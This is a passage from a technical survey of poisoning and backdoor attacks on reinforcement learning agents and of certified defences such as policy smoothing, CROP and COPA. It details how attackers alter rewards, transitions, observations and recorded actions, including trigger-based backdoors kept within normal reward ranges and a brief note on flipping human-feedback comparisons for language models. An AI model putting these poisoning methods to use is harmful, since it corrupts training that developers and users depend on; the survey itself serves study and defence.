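*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) considers attackers who change either the rewards or the transition probabilities. The victim maximises its undiscounted average reward per step. The attacker knows the original environment but not the victim's algorithm. The analysis requires that every policy eventually visit every state.

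In one version, the victim plans its policy in an environment the attacker has already altered. The attack cost is the overall size of the change to the table of rewards or transitions, counted once. The target policy has to beat every other policy by a margin. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are almost ten million other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that beating the 40 that differ from the target in a single state is enough. If the attacker changes only rewards, these 40 conditions are linear, and the problem is convex and always has a solution.

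The paper also gives upper and lower bounds on the cost of the optimal reward change. Both use a number calculated for each of the 40 policies. This number is the amount by which the policy's average reward exceeds the target's, plus the margin, all divided by the share of time the policy spends in the state where the two differ. Rarely visited states therefore need larger changes. The optimal cost is at most the combined size of these numbers, counting negative ones as zero. It is at least α/2 times the largest, where α measures the overlap between the possible next states of the two least similar state-action pairs. If two state-action pairs have no possible next state in common, α is zero and the lower bound is of no use.

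Changing transitions is harder because it also changes how often each policy visits each state, so the conditions are no longer linear. The attack may even be impossible, since the attacker cannot change the rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues give sufficient conditions for success. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) extends the method to attackers who change rewards and transitions together, and to victims that discount later rewards.

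When the victim learns online, each change the attacker makes to the victim's experience adds to the total cost of the attack. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) use the work of Rakhsha and colleagues to show that if the victim's regret over T steps grows on the order of √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, then so does the total change in rewards.

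### When false rewards must stay within a range

Rangi and colleagues also show that some attacks fail if every reward, whether genuine or altered by the attacker, must lie between 0 and 1. They allow the attacker to interfere only when the victim departs from the target policy, because otherwise the total interference would grow in proportion to time.

Under these limits, an attacker can still control a bandit by reporting a reward of 0 for every other arm, provided the target arm's average reward is above 0. This is not always enough when an action also affects the next state. Rangi and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B, and episodes of two steps. Staying earns a reward of 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and switching states earns 1. The attacker wants the victim to always stay. The table compares two plans for a victim that starts in A, after the attacker has made the second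 as unattractive as the limits allow.

| What the attacker can change | Stay, then stay | Switch, then stay |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Actions only | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Both | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |

An attacker who changes only rewards can cancel the reward for switching, but the victim still reaches B and gets 0.6 there by staying. Staying in B is a target action, so the attacker may not change its reward. An attacker who changes only actions can keep the victim in A but can do no better than a tie. Staying is the worst action in A, which is the case Liu and Lai exclude. An attacker who can change both keeps the victim in A and reports a reward of 0 for the attempt to switch.

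This combined attack works in any such environment, as long as every target action has a positive average reward, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. If the victim's regret over T episodes is of the order of √T, so are the number of actions the attacker changes and the total change in reward, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack can succeed against every such victim if its total interference grows more slowly than √T, because at least one known algorithm tolerates that much. The attack can require less interference against particular victims, such as those in Liu and Lai's experiments.

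If rewards can take any value, the attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone. It makes the reward for every departure from the target policy so negative that no later gain could compensate. It has to estimate the average rewards but not the transitions, and the total change is still of the order of √T.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether reward poisoning can succeed in linear environments, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The attacker looks for altered rewards that stay within a size limit, leave the rewards for target actions unchanged, and make the target action the best by a positive margin in every state the target policy visits. If such rewards exist, the attacker can control any victim whose average regret vanishes over time, at a total cost that grows more slowly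 than T. If they don't, the paper proves that at least one standard algorithm resists every such attack, even though it has no built-in defences.

### Where the proofs depend on a table

The log T and √T bounds all assume a limit on the victim's regret, which deep agents generally don't guarantee. Even if the attacker makes the target policy optimal, a deep agent may settle on a different policy, and the attacker may have to keep intervening.

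Zhang and colleagues' lower threshold relies on each Q-learning update changing only one entry of the table. In a neural network, an update that raises one Q-value can lower another, so the victim's Q-values need not stay between those of the two copies. The proof also relies on Q-learning converging, which requires the victim to try every action in every state repeatedly. An agent that sees camera images may never see the same state twice, in which case the covering time in the bound for the non-adaptive attack is infinite.

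In a finite table, the smallest gap between the best action and the next best is also positive, unless two actions tie exactly. If states are continuous and Q-values change smoothly, the gap shrinks to zero wherever the best action switches. Then no positive attack budget is small enough to guarantee that the victim learns the correct policy everywhere. Liu and Lai's bound divides by a similar gap, so it becomes infinite if that gap has no positive minimum.

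The proof for the adaptive attack adds up, over all states, the number of visits the attacker needs to teach the victim an action in each state. It assumes that the victim keeps what it has learned in one state while the attacker works on another. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so teaching it an action in one state can undo what it learned in another. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a DQN, but none of these theorems covers that experiment.

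Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried to extend their test to deep reinforcement learning by training a network to find features that make an environment look approximately linear. The test correctly predicted which of these approximations were easy to attack, but the researchers caution that it may offer no guarantee for the original environment.

In Rangi and colleagues' two-state example, an attacker who can change only rewards cannot make staying the better plan. This holds however the victim learns, with or without a neural network, because it depends only on the returns of the two plans. But a deep agent that never discovers the better plan may still do what the attacker wants.

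## Attacks on a deep agent while it is learning

An attacker who wanted exact control over a deep agent during training would have to plan for every network weight, the replay buffer's contents and the optimiser's state. Attackers avoid this by shrinking the attack state, by copying the victim and planning for a single update, or by ignoring the victim's internals and giving it a consistent false task to learn.

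### A DQN with most of its layers frozen

In an appendix to their 2020 paper on Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues attack a DQN that plays CartPole. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and receives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track, or the episode reaches its 200-step limit. The victim had already learned to reach that limit when the attack began, and it kept training while the attacker altered its rewards. The attacker wanted to make the victim's policy as poor as possible, so the attack cost at each step was the expected return of the victim's current policy.

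Zhang and colleagues froze every layer of the victim's network except the last, to reduce the size of the attack state. The frozen layers turn the position of the cart and pole into a fixed list of features, and training changes only the weights that combine these features into two Q-values. If the last frozen layer had 64 units, the attacker would have to track only 130 weights.

They trained an attacker with TD3 and compared it with a naive one that subtracts 1.1 from every reward. The victim's performance fell much faster under the TD3 attack, although the paper shows this only as curves. The naive attack turns each reward of 1 into −0.1, so the victim's best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible, which ends the episode. In HalfCheetah every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so subtracting a constant from every reward would leave the best policy unchanged.

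The experiment provides little evidence about attacks on a full network, because a real attacker cannot freeze the victim's layers. With fixed features, the victim's Q-values are linear in the weights it learns. Freezing the layers also does not shrink the replay buffer, and the description of the experiment does not explain how the attacker represented the buffer. The description also gives no perturbation budget for the TD3 attacker, which may have done better partly by making changes larger than 1.1.

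Zhang and colleagues describe a standard schedule of 5,000 runs, each 1,000 steps long, for training their TD3 attackers. If they followed it here, the attacker had to reset the trained victim thousands of times before the real attack.

### Planning one update ahead

In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) attack victims that learn by policy gradient. Such a victim plays with its current policy to collect a batch of states, actions and rewards, adjusts its weights to make the better-rewarded actions more likely, then discards the batch and plays again. The attacker sees each batch and can alter it before the victim learns from it.

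Suppose the victim makes K updates and the attacker may interfere with at most C of them. Ideally the attacker would choose all its changes together, to minimise the total return of all the policies the victim will go through. But later batches do not exist yet, and what they contain will depend on the attack. The attacker also has to decide which updates to attack, and there are more than 10²⁶³ ways to pick 300 updates out of 1,000. Sun and colleagues therefore have the attacker consider only the next update and decide on the spot whether it is worth attacking. For each batch, it does the following:

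1. It trains its own value network on the true data. The victim's value network may be wrong by now, because it has learned from false data.
2. It copies the victim's weights and computes the policy the victim would have after learning from the true batch.
3. It searches for changes to the batch that would give the next policy the lowest return.
4. It measures how much the next policy would differ with and without these changes.
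5. It delivers the altered batch if this difference is large compared with those for earlier batches, and the true batch otherwise.

The threshold in step 5 depends on the remaining budget. If the attacker has 30 attacks and 100 updates left, it attacks when the difference is in the top 30% of those seen so far.

In step 3, the attacker has to estimate the return of a policy that has never acted. It uses the average over the batch of

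(new probability of a ÷ old probability of a) × (return that followed a − value of the state)

where a is the action the victim took. If an action with probability 0.5 led to a return 10 higher than expected, a new policy that lowers its probability to 0.4 reduces this term from 10 to 8. The attacker therefore looks for false data that will make the victim abandon the actions that worked best.

The search follows the slope of this estimate with respect to each false reward. The slope has a formula for a simple victim but not for PPO, because PPO's update is itself the result of an optimisation. For PPO, the attacker instead adds a small amount to one reward, simulates the update and notes how the estimate changes, then repeats this for the next reward. With 1,000 rewards in a batch, each step of the search takes 1,000 simulated updates. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the computing burden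 is relatively high.

An attacker needs white-box access to copy the victim's weights. Without it, the attacker trains an imitation of the victim, using the victim's algorithm and the data it passes on to the victim. Sun and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker still has to know which algorithm the victim uses. In both versions, the attacker can handle a network of realistic size because it only has to run the victim's update, not plan over the weights. Sun and colleagues tested policy networks with two layers of 64 units, or about 5,100 weights for the Hopper robot.

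The experiments covered four algorithms (vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO) and five tasks, from CartPole to HalfCheetah, with ten runs each. Each victim made about 1,000 updates. The attack lowered rewards more than random changes did, and in almost all cases more than a version that computed the same changes but chose at random which updates to attack. The imitation-based attack also worked, though less well than the one that copied the weights. An attacker able to alter states, actions or rewards did more damage by choosing the most harmful one to alter at each update than by always altering the same one. The paper gives these results as curves.

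Random changes sometimes helped the victim learn. A policy-gradient victim learns partly by chance, and a false reward can push it towards an action that turns out to be good.

In two other tests, CartPole and a spacecraft-landing game, the attacker tried to make the victim always go right, and succeeded through each of the three channels. An older method, which alters each observation to make the target action slightly more likely than the others, usually failed even with much larger changes. That method had worked against DQN, which always takes its top-rated action when it is not exploring. A policy-gradient victim samples its actions, so if it gives the target action a probability of 0.51, it still does something else 49% of the time.

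Sun and colleagues limit the root-mean-square change to the rewards in each batch. With a limit of 1 and a batch of 1,000, the attacker can change every reward by 1, or a single reward by about 32. Their limit on actions is unclear. They write that a limit of 0.1 lets the attacker flip up to 10% of the actions in CartPole, but their formula divides the number of flips by the square root of the batch size, which would allow only one flip in a batch of 100.

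### A consistent false task

An attacker does not need a model of the victim if it can rely on the victim to learn well. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) assume that the attacker knows neither the victim's algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. They also assume that the attacker sees the current state, action and reward, but has too little computing power to learn from past data.

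The attacker chooses a false reward function and keeps it fixed. Whenever the victim takes action a in state s, the attacker replaces the true reward with the false one for s and a. The victim is then in an ordinary environment whose rules never change, and if it learns well, it will learn the behaviour that the false rewards favour. The attacker can predict this outcome without knowing the weights of the victim's network.

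Xu and colleagues assume that, in any fixed environment, a victim that trains for T steps has a probability of at least 1 − p of finding a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible and whose actions differ from the optimal ones by at most δ on average. If the victim has a short list of actions, this difference is the share of steps on which it does not take the optimal one.

The assumption also limits how often the attacker has to interfere. If the false rewards equal the true ones for all the actions that are optimal in the false task, the attacker pays only when the victim does something else. With a list of actions, the number of altered steps is on average at most

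[(1 − p) δ + p] × T

With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, this is about 6% of all steps. Liu and Lai's bound for tabular agents uses the same idea, but the regret of those agents has a proven limit. Xu and colleagues have to assume that a deep agent learns efficiently.

They call an attack (V, B, C)-efficient if the best policy the victim learns has expected return V, the largest change to any reward is B, and the expected number of steps altered is C. Every attack is efficient for some V, B and C, so the definition is useful only for comparing attacks, with lower values being better.

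Two proposed attacks give the victim a false task built on a policy that the attacker draws at random before training begins. In the "action evasion" attack, the attacker subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the victim does roughly what the random policy would do. In the "action inducing" attack, the attacker subtracts the penalty whenever the victim does anything else.

Making a victim avoid randomly chosen actions can be harmful in a maze. Suppose the way out leads through ten crossroads, each with four directions of which only one is right. If the attacker forbids a random direction at each crossroads, the chance that it blocks the way out at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. In an open field, the victim could take another route, so the attack would do little harm. The action inducing attack is better suited to an open field, because a victim that follows random directions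 is unlikely ever to reach its destination.

Xu and colleagues tested two variants of DQN on four simple control tasks, and DDPG, TD3, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) on four simulated robots. They capped the share of steps the attacker could alter, mostly at between 0.5% and 20%. The table gives results for Hopper, where the victims trained for 600,000 steps. Each entry is the return of the best policy the victim found during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, these returns were 3,496 for SAC and 3,502 for TD3.

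| Victim | Attack | 0.1% of steps altered | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Same change at random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| | Action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| | Action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3 | Same change at random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| | Action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| | Action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

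When the attacker altered 2% of steps, action evasion kept both victims from ever learning to hop. No attack had much effect at 0.1%. At that level the attacker reaches its limit after only 600 false rewards, and the victim then trains on true ones, which presumably gives it time to recover. The action inducing attack did worse at 2% than at 1%, but results varied so much between runs that this may be chance.

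The attack alters few steps, but the changes are large. Each change to a Hopper reward was 25, while a good policy earns about 3.5 per step. Altering 1% of the steps means 6,000 changes totaling 150,000, or as much as the victim could have earned in about 43 good episodes. A further cap limited the total change in each episode to 2,500, or 100 altered steps. This makes the false task slightly inconsistent, because the same action earns its true reward once the attacker has reached the cap.

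Neither attack was always more harmful. Action evasion did much more harm to DDPG on HalfCheetah, while action inducing did much more harm to a DQN variant on MountainCar. Both failed in a few cases, such as against a DQN variant on the spacecraft task. Xu and colleagues suggest that this victim may not have learned as well as they assumed. If so, the attacks failed because a victim that does not reliably learn the true task will not reliably learn a false one either.

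Xu and colleagues motivate their attack with agents whose rewards come from human feedback, which a malicious user can falsify. Many language models learn from human feedback in the form of comparisons. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on the reward model. An attacker who can only reverse some of the comparisons cannot set a reward of −25, and the reversals affect the language model through the reward model. Xu and colleagues did not test their attack on such a system, and the share of comparisons an attacker would have to reverse cannot be estimated from the share of rewards altered in Hopper.

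### Backdoors

No one will deploy a victim that never learns its task, so an attacker who plants a backdoor has two aims. The victim should take a target action whenever it sees the trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of the image, and its return should match a clean agent's when the trigger is absent.

Early attacks of this kind, such as TrojDRL, inserted the trigger into some of the victim's observations and then set the reward to a fixed positive number if the victim took the target action and to its negative otherwise. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that fixed rewards are not always enough to make the victim learn the target action. If another action leads to high rewards later, the bonus for the target action may be too small to outweigh them. A large bonus can also lead the victim to take a longer route to its goal, because it then has more chances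 to see the trigger and earn the bonus.

Their own attack cancels the future. When the victim sees the trigger in a state, takes an action and moves to s′, the attacker sets the reward to

(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the return the victim can expect from s′ onwards. Those later rewards are worth γV(s′) to the victim, so the two terms cancel and the total is 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 50, for example, the false reward is −48.5 for the target action and −49.5 for another action that also leads to s′. The attacker also adjusts the reward one step earlier, so that meeting the trigger does not change the value of the states before it.

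Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal in this false task if and only if it always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is optimal for the real task at all other times. They assume that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows V. The proof does not guarantee that a deep agent will find such a policy.

V changes as the victim's network changes, so the attacker needs some information about the victim's progress. It needs only two numbers for each altered step, the values before and after it. The attacker waits until the victim has finished an episode, picks a small random share of the steps, and estimates these values from the rewards in the rest of the recorded episode. It then inserts the trigger and the false rewards before the victim learns from the episode. The attacker must have broken into the computer on which the victim trains,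 but it doesn't need to know the environment's dynamics or the victim's weights.

The table compares this attack with versions of two earlier ones, TrojDRL and BadRL, in which the attacker does not alter the victim's actions. All victims were trained with PPO. Success is the probability that the victim takes the target action when every observation contains the trigger. Return is a percentage of a clean agent's return, capped at 100%. Rathbun and colleagues averaged over three runs and report results for the better of two reward sizes for each attack.

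| Environment | SleeperNets: success | Return | TrojDRL: success | Return | BadRL: success | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a highway | 100% | 99% | 57% | 91% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Steering a robot car safely | 100% | 97% | 87% | 81% | 71% | 84% |
| Trading bitcoin | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 39% | 100% |
| Car racing | 100% | 97% | 73% | 27% | 44% | 98% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 84% |
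| Q*bert (Atari) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 47% | 100% |

The two Atari games on which researchers had tested the earlier attacks proved to be easy targets. The differences are larger on the driving tasks.

The attacker can alter fewer steps by doing so only while the victim responds imperfectly to the trigger. This reduced the share of altered steps to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in bitcoin trading. On the highway task, the attack passed 95% success by altering 0.25% of the steps, whereas TrojDRL needed 2.5% to pass 90% and reduced the victim's return by 11%. Rathbun and colleagues attribute the advantage to seeing whole episodes before altering them, because in that comparison they had switched off the term −γV(s′) and given all the attacks the same reward size.

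### Backdoors with ordinary-looking rewards

A reward of −48.5 is easy to spot in an environment where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would remove most of the attacker's signal even if nobody noticed the attack. Five months after *SleeperNets*, the same three researchers addressed this problem in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024). They report that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards between −5 and +6 in Q*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1. A rule that flags anything outside the true range would catch such rewards and raise no false alarms.

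They also prove that an attacker who keeps rewards within the ordinary range can fail. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the target action ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first action is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99. The attacker can offer at most 1 for the target action, so the victim will not choose it. Forcing the victim to take the target action more often during training does not help, because the victim only learns more reliably that the action is bad. Similarly, Rangi and colleagues found that when the victim uses a table of states, an attacker limited to ordinary rewards had to change the victim's actions as well as its rewards.

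The attacker solves this by falsifying the record of what the victim did. After an episode ends, it looks for steps where the victim's action led to a high return. It inserts the trigger into the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. If the victim drove forward and did well, the record now shows that it saw the trigger, turned right and did well. In the example above, the target action then appears to be worth 99 too, and a bonus within the permitted range is enough to make it the best. Unlike in Liu and Lai's attack, the victim never takes the false action in the environment, so the false action does not directly harm the victim's performance during training.

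The attacker trains its own Q-network to estimate which actions lead to high returns. According to Rathbun and colleagues, this attack reached 100% success in several environments while keeping rewards within the true range, and it had little effect on the victim's ordinary performance. They tested it on Atari games, computer network defence, simplified driving and safe navigation. In *SleeperNets* they had argued that an attacker does not need to alter actions, but this holds only if it can choose rewards of any size.

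An attacker may not need access to the training computer. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) considers a malicious developer of the simulator in which the victim trains. The developer subtly changes how the simulated world behaves, without seeing or altering the rewards. The paper offers a theoretical guarantee of success for this attack, called Daze, and reports that it does at least as well as traditional backdoor attacks. Because Daze works entirely through the environment's dynamics, checking or clipping the rewards would not reveal it.

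### How far these attacks are from the best possible

None of these researchers could compare an attack with the optimal one, because nobody knows how to compute the optimal attack on a deep network in training. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. But if two attackers obey the same limits and one does less damage, its attack falls short of the optimal one by at least the difference in damage.

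Xu and colleagues compared action evasion with the method of Sun and colleagues. The victim was a PPO agent learning to control Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, over 600 episodes. They ran action evasion in Sun and colleagues' code, with the same limit on changes per batch. They also tried versions in which the attacker forbade the actions of a moderately good agent or an expert, instead of those of a random policy.

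| Attack | Victim's average return during training |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| Planning one update ahead, with an imitation of the victim | 25.49 |
| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, moderately good policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 |

The attacker that knew the victim's algorithm and simulated one update ahead lowered the return only about 14% as much as action evasion with an expert policy, which follows a fixed rule. It also took 7,050 seconds of computing, compared with 136 for action evasion with a random policy. These results come from a single task, and an attacker with an expert policy knows far more about the environment than either paper's black-box attacker. Even so, action evasion lowered the return about twice as much with an expert policy as with a random one, so neither black-box attack was close to the most harmful one possible.

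The result fits a warning in Sun and colleagues' own analysis. They show that planning one update at a time can be optimal for the whole run only under a demanding condition. With two updates, the change to the first batch that most lowers the return of the next policy must point in the same direction as the change that most lowers the return of the policy after it. An attacker can check this only after seeing the second batch. Passing the check would not prove that the attack was optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

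Choosing the most harmful false task does not produce the best attack either. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy in the real task the best in the false one, but the attacker then has to alter almost every step. When Xu and colleagues limited this attack to 1% of steps, with no limit on the size of each change, the TD3 victim on Hopper still reached 3,157 and the SAC victim 3,521. Under the same cap, action evasion with a random policy did far more damage to both victims, even though its intended result is less harmful, because the attacker no longer has to alter rewards once the victim has learned to avoid the penalties.

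Backdoor attacks have reached a success rate of 100%, so the open question is how little data the attacker has to alter. Six steps per million is a very small share, but the guarantee in *SleeperNets* concerns which policy is optimal in the false task and does not give a minimum number of altered steps. Rathbun and colleagues used hand-made triggers and chose the steps to alter at random. They expect that optimising the trigger would reduce the number further.

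## Guarantees on the least an attacker must spend

A successful attack shows that its budget was large enough, but a smaller one might have worked too. To rule that out, a defender needs a certificate, which is a proof that holds for every attack within a given budget. The lower threshold for Q-learning described earlier is one, but it relies on the victim's table. Most certificates for deep agents are obtained by changing how the victim acts or trains, for example by adding random noise, so that an attack has a limited effect whatever the network computes. This avoids the need to analyse the network.

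### Adding noise to observations

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), the victim adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number it observes before passing the result to its policy network. The square root of the sum of the attacker's squared changes over the whole episode cannot exceed a budget B. The attacker can spread this budget over many steps or save it for a few important ones.

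Suppose the smoothed victim wins with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, it then wins with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. A victim that wins 99% of games without an attack still wins at least 91% if B = σ, 63% if B = 2σ and 25% if B = 3σ. An attacker who wants to cut the win rate from 99% to 50% must therefore spend at least 2.33σ.

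The certificate works because the noisy observations the victim receives under a small attack could have arisen almost as easily without one. Researchers had already used this argument for image classifiers, but an attacker of an agent can watch how the victim responds to earlier noise and adjust its later changes. Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds against such an attacker. In the worst case, the attacker can do no better than to use its whole budget on one number in the first observation. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which an attack achieves the bound exactly, so no stronger formula can hold for every policy and environment.

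A defender can also bound the average return by applying the same formula to each possible score. Suppose a victim scores 200 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, for an average of 190. If B = σ, it still scores 200 in at least 61% of episodes, so its average is at least 161. The defender has to estimate these probabilities from test episodes. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and a confidence level of 95%. Even if a victim wins all 10,000, the defender can only conclude at that confidence level that its win rate is at least about 99.97%, so the certificate cannot guarantee that it wins half its games if B exceeds 3.43σ.

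They tested the method on CartPole, Mountain Car, the Atari game Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed victim's guaranteed return against any attack was higher than an ordinary victim's measured return under an actual attack. That attack used its budget only at steps where a forced mistake would lower the victim's Q-value by more than a set amount.

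The certificate failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The formula allows for a single change ruining all later rewards, but in Pong losing one point hardly affects the next. To disrupt 25 points as strongly as one, an attacker needs five times the total budget, and the victim cannot tolerate the fivefold increase in noise needed to match that budget.

Later papers seek stronger guarantees from the same idea. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to compute a lower bound on the mean return directly, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) aims to enlarge the attacker's budget that the certificate covers. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) finds that training the victim to avoid risk generally raises its guaranteed performance, especially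 when the attacker's budget is large, but that too much risk aversion lowers it again.

### Certifying single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the attacker's change at each step to a length of ε and begin by certifying individual actions. At every step, the victim computes its Q-values for many noisy copies of the observation, averages them, and takes the action with the highest average. These averages can change only gradually as the observation changes. Suppose the averages of the best two actions lie at fractions q₁ and q₂ of the range of possible Q-values. No change shorter than

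r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can then alter the victim's action. With q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, r is about 0.29σ. Adding more noise does not always help, because it also brings the two averages closer together.

If the environment is deterministic, a search can turn these results into a bound on the return. For a given ε, the search lists the actions an attacker might be able to force at each step, follows every resulting branch, and reports the lowest return it finds. The number of branches can grow quickly, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million branches.

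Another CROP certificate avoids the search by adding noise throughout the episode, as Kumar and colleagues do. It guarantees that the victim's median return under attack is at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of its returns without one, where H is the number of steps. With ε = σ/10, that is the 16th percentile for 100 steps but only the 0.13th for 900. The proof assumes the attacker's changes are fixed in advance, but the theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the same bound for an attacker that reacts to the noise.

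CROP's results depend heavily on the game. Freeway victims tolerated a lot of noise, and Wu and colleagues tested noise levels (σ) above 1. In Pong, values of σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all of the training methods, and the search gave a non-zero guarantee only for small budgets. Over a wide range of budgets, the guaranteed return equalled the victim's return under projected gradient descent. At those budgets, no attack can do more harm than projected gradient descent, apart from sampling error. Some of them may be budgets at which no attack does any harm.

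### Robust training without a guarantee on returns

Researchers often train the victim to withstand false observations and then measure its return under known attacks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), by Huan Zhang's team, defines the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the attacker falsifies only what the victim observes. The team's method for DQN adds a term to the training objective that encourages the victim to keep its preferred action when the observation changes. The method can also certify individual actions, but Kumar and colleagues point out that little can be inferred about the return from these certificates once even one action in the episode might change.

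In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained the victim against a learned attacker, alternating between training the attacker with the victim fixed and training the victim with the attacker fixed. The victim sees only false observations, so it may need to remember earlier ones to work out its true state. The 2020 paper had already found that the best defence may not be a single fixed rule that maps the current observation to an action.

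A third approach uses worst-case value estimates. CARRL, one of the methods tested with CROP, calculates how low each action's Q-value could be if the observation is false, and picks the action whose lowest possible value is highest. If false observations could make the value of braking range from 5 to 6 and the value of accelerating from 2 to 9, the victim brakes. Wu and colleagues consider CARRL suitable only for environments with few dimensions. RadialRL uses similar bounds during training to minimise an upper limit on the victim's loss under attack.

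A victim's apparent robustness depends on the attack used to test it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on Hopper, an ordinary policy's return was about five times as high under the strongest earlier heuristic as under PA-AD with the same budget. A tester who used only the heuristic would therefore have badly overestimated the policy's robustness. Similarly, the Go program that had been through nine rounds of defence beat every attacker it had trained against but lost to later ones.

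CROP provides a check that does not depend on any attacker. Some victims had the same return under attack but very different certificates, so either the attack missed a weakness in some of them or their certificates were too pessimistic. RadialRL had the strongest certificates on Freeway, and a version of the 2020 method had the strongest for individual actions in Pong. Training on noisy or attacked observations alone helped much less on Freeway, where those victims' certificates barely improved when Wu and colleagues increased σ.

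### Putting the training data to a vote

Noise on observations does not protect a victim whose training data the attacker has altered. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, offer a certificate for victims that learn from a fixed collection of recorded episodes:

1. A fixed rule assigns each episode to one of u groups, using only the contents of that episode.
2. The defender trains a separate policy on each group.
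3. At each step the policies vote, and the victim takes the action with the most votes. A fixed order of the actions settles ties.

Adding or removing an episode affects only one group, so it can change only one policy. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups. Each change can move at most one vote from the leading action to the runner-up. If these actions have n₁ and n₂ votes and the leader wins ties, the leader still wins after up to (n₁ − n₂)/2 changes, rounded down.

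In an example from the paper, six policies choose between actions 1 and 2, and action 1 wins ties. At one step, the vote is 5 to 1 for action 1. Two changes could make it 3 to 3, which action 1 still wins, so the tolerance is 2. At the next step the vote is 3 to 3, and a single change can reverse the result. The victim can strengthen this step by pooling votes from the last seven steps, which gives 36 to 6. Each corrupted policy can now change seven votes. Two can bring the vote to 22 to 20, and a third would reverse the result, so the tolerance is again 2.

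The table gives results for DQN with 50 groups. Returns are averages without an attack, and tolerance is the average number of changes that the vote at a step can withstand. Highway is a simulated driving task.

| Task | Return, ordinary DQN | Return, one-step vote | Return, four-step vote | Tolerance, one-step vote | Tolerance, four-step vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
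| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Pooling helps a little in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep moving forward. In the other two tasks, the right action changes often, and old votes interfere with choosing it.

Fifty policies can tolerate at most 25 changes, however much data there is. That is about 0.02% of the 121,892 Freeway episodes and 0.01% of the 209,049 Breakout episodes. Tolerating changes to 1% of the Breakout episodes would take at least 4,180 policies, each trained on about 50 episodes, which are probably too few to learn the game.

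An attacker may need to change many more training episodes than the certificate indicates. Wu and colleagues prove only that there is some learning algorithm for which one change beyond the one-step tolerance can be enough. Each of the 50 Breakout policies learns from about 4,200 episodes, and changing one of them is unlikely to reverse a DQN's vote.

How hard it is to compute an attack on a pooled vote depends on the attacker's aim. The attacker can find in polynomial time the smallest number of policies it must corrupt to make the victim choose any other action. If the attacker wants to force a particular action, the problem is NP-complete. This difficulty comes from the voting rule and would be the same if the policies were simple tables.

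### Adding noise to training

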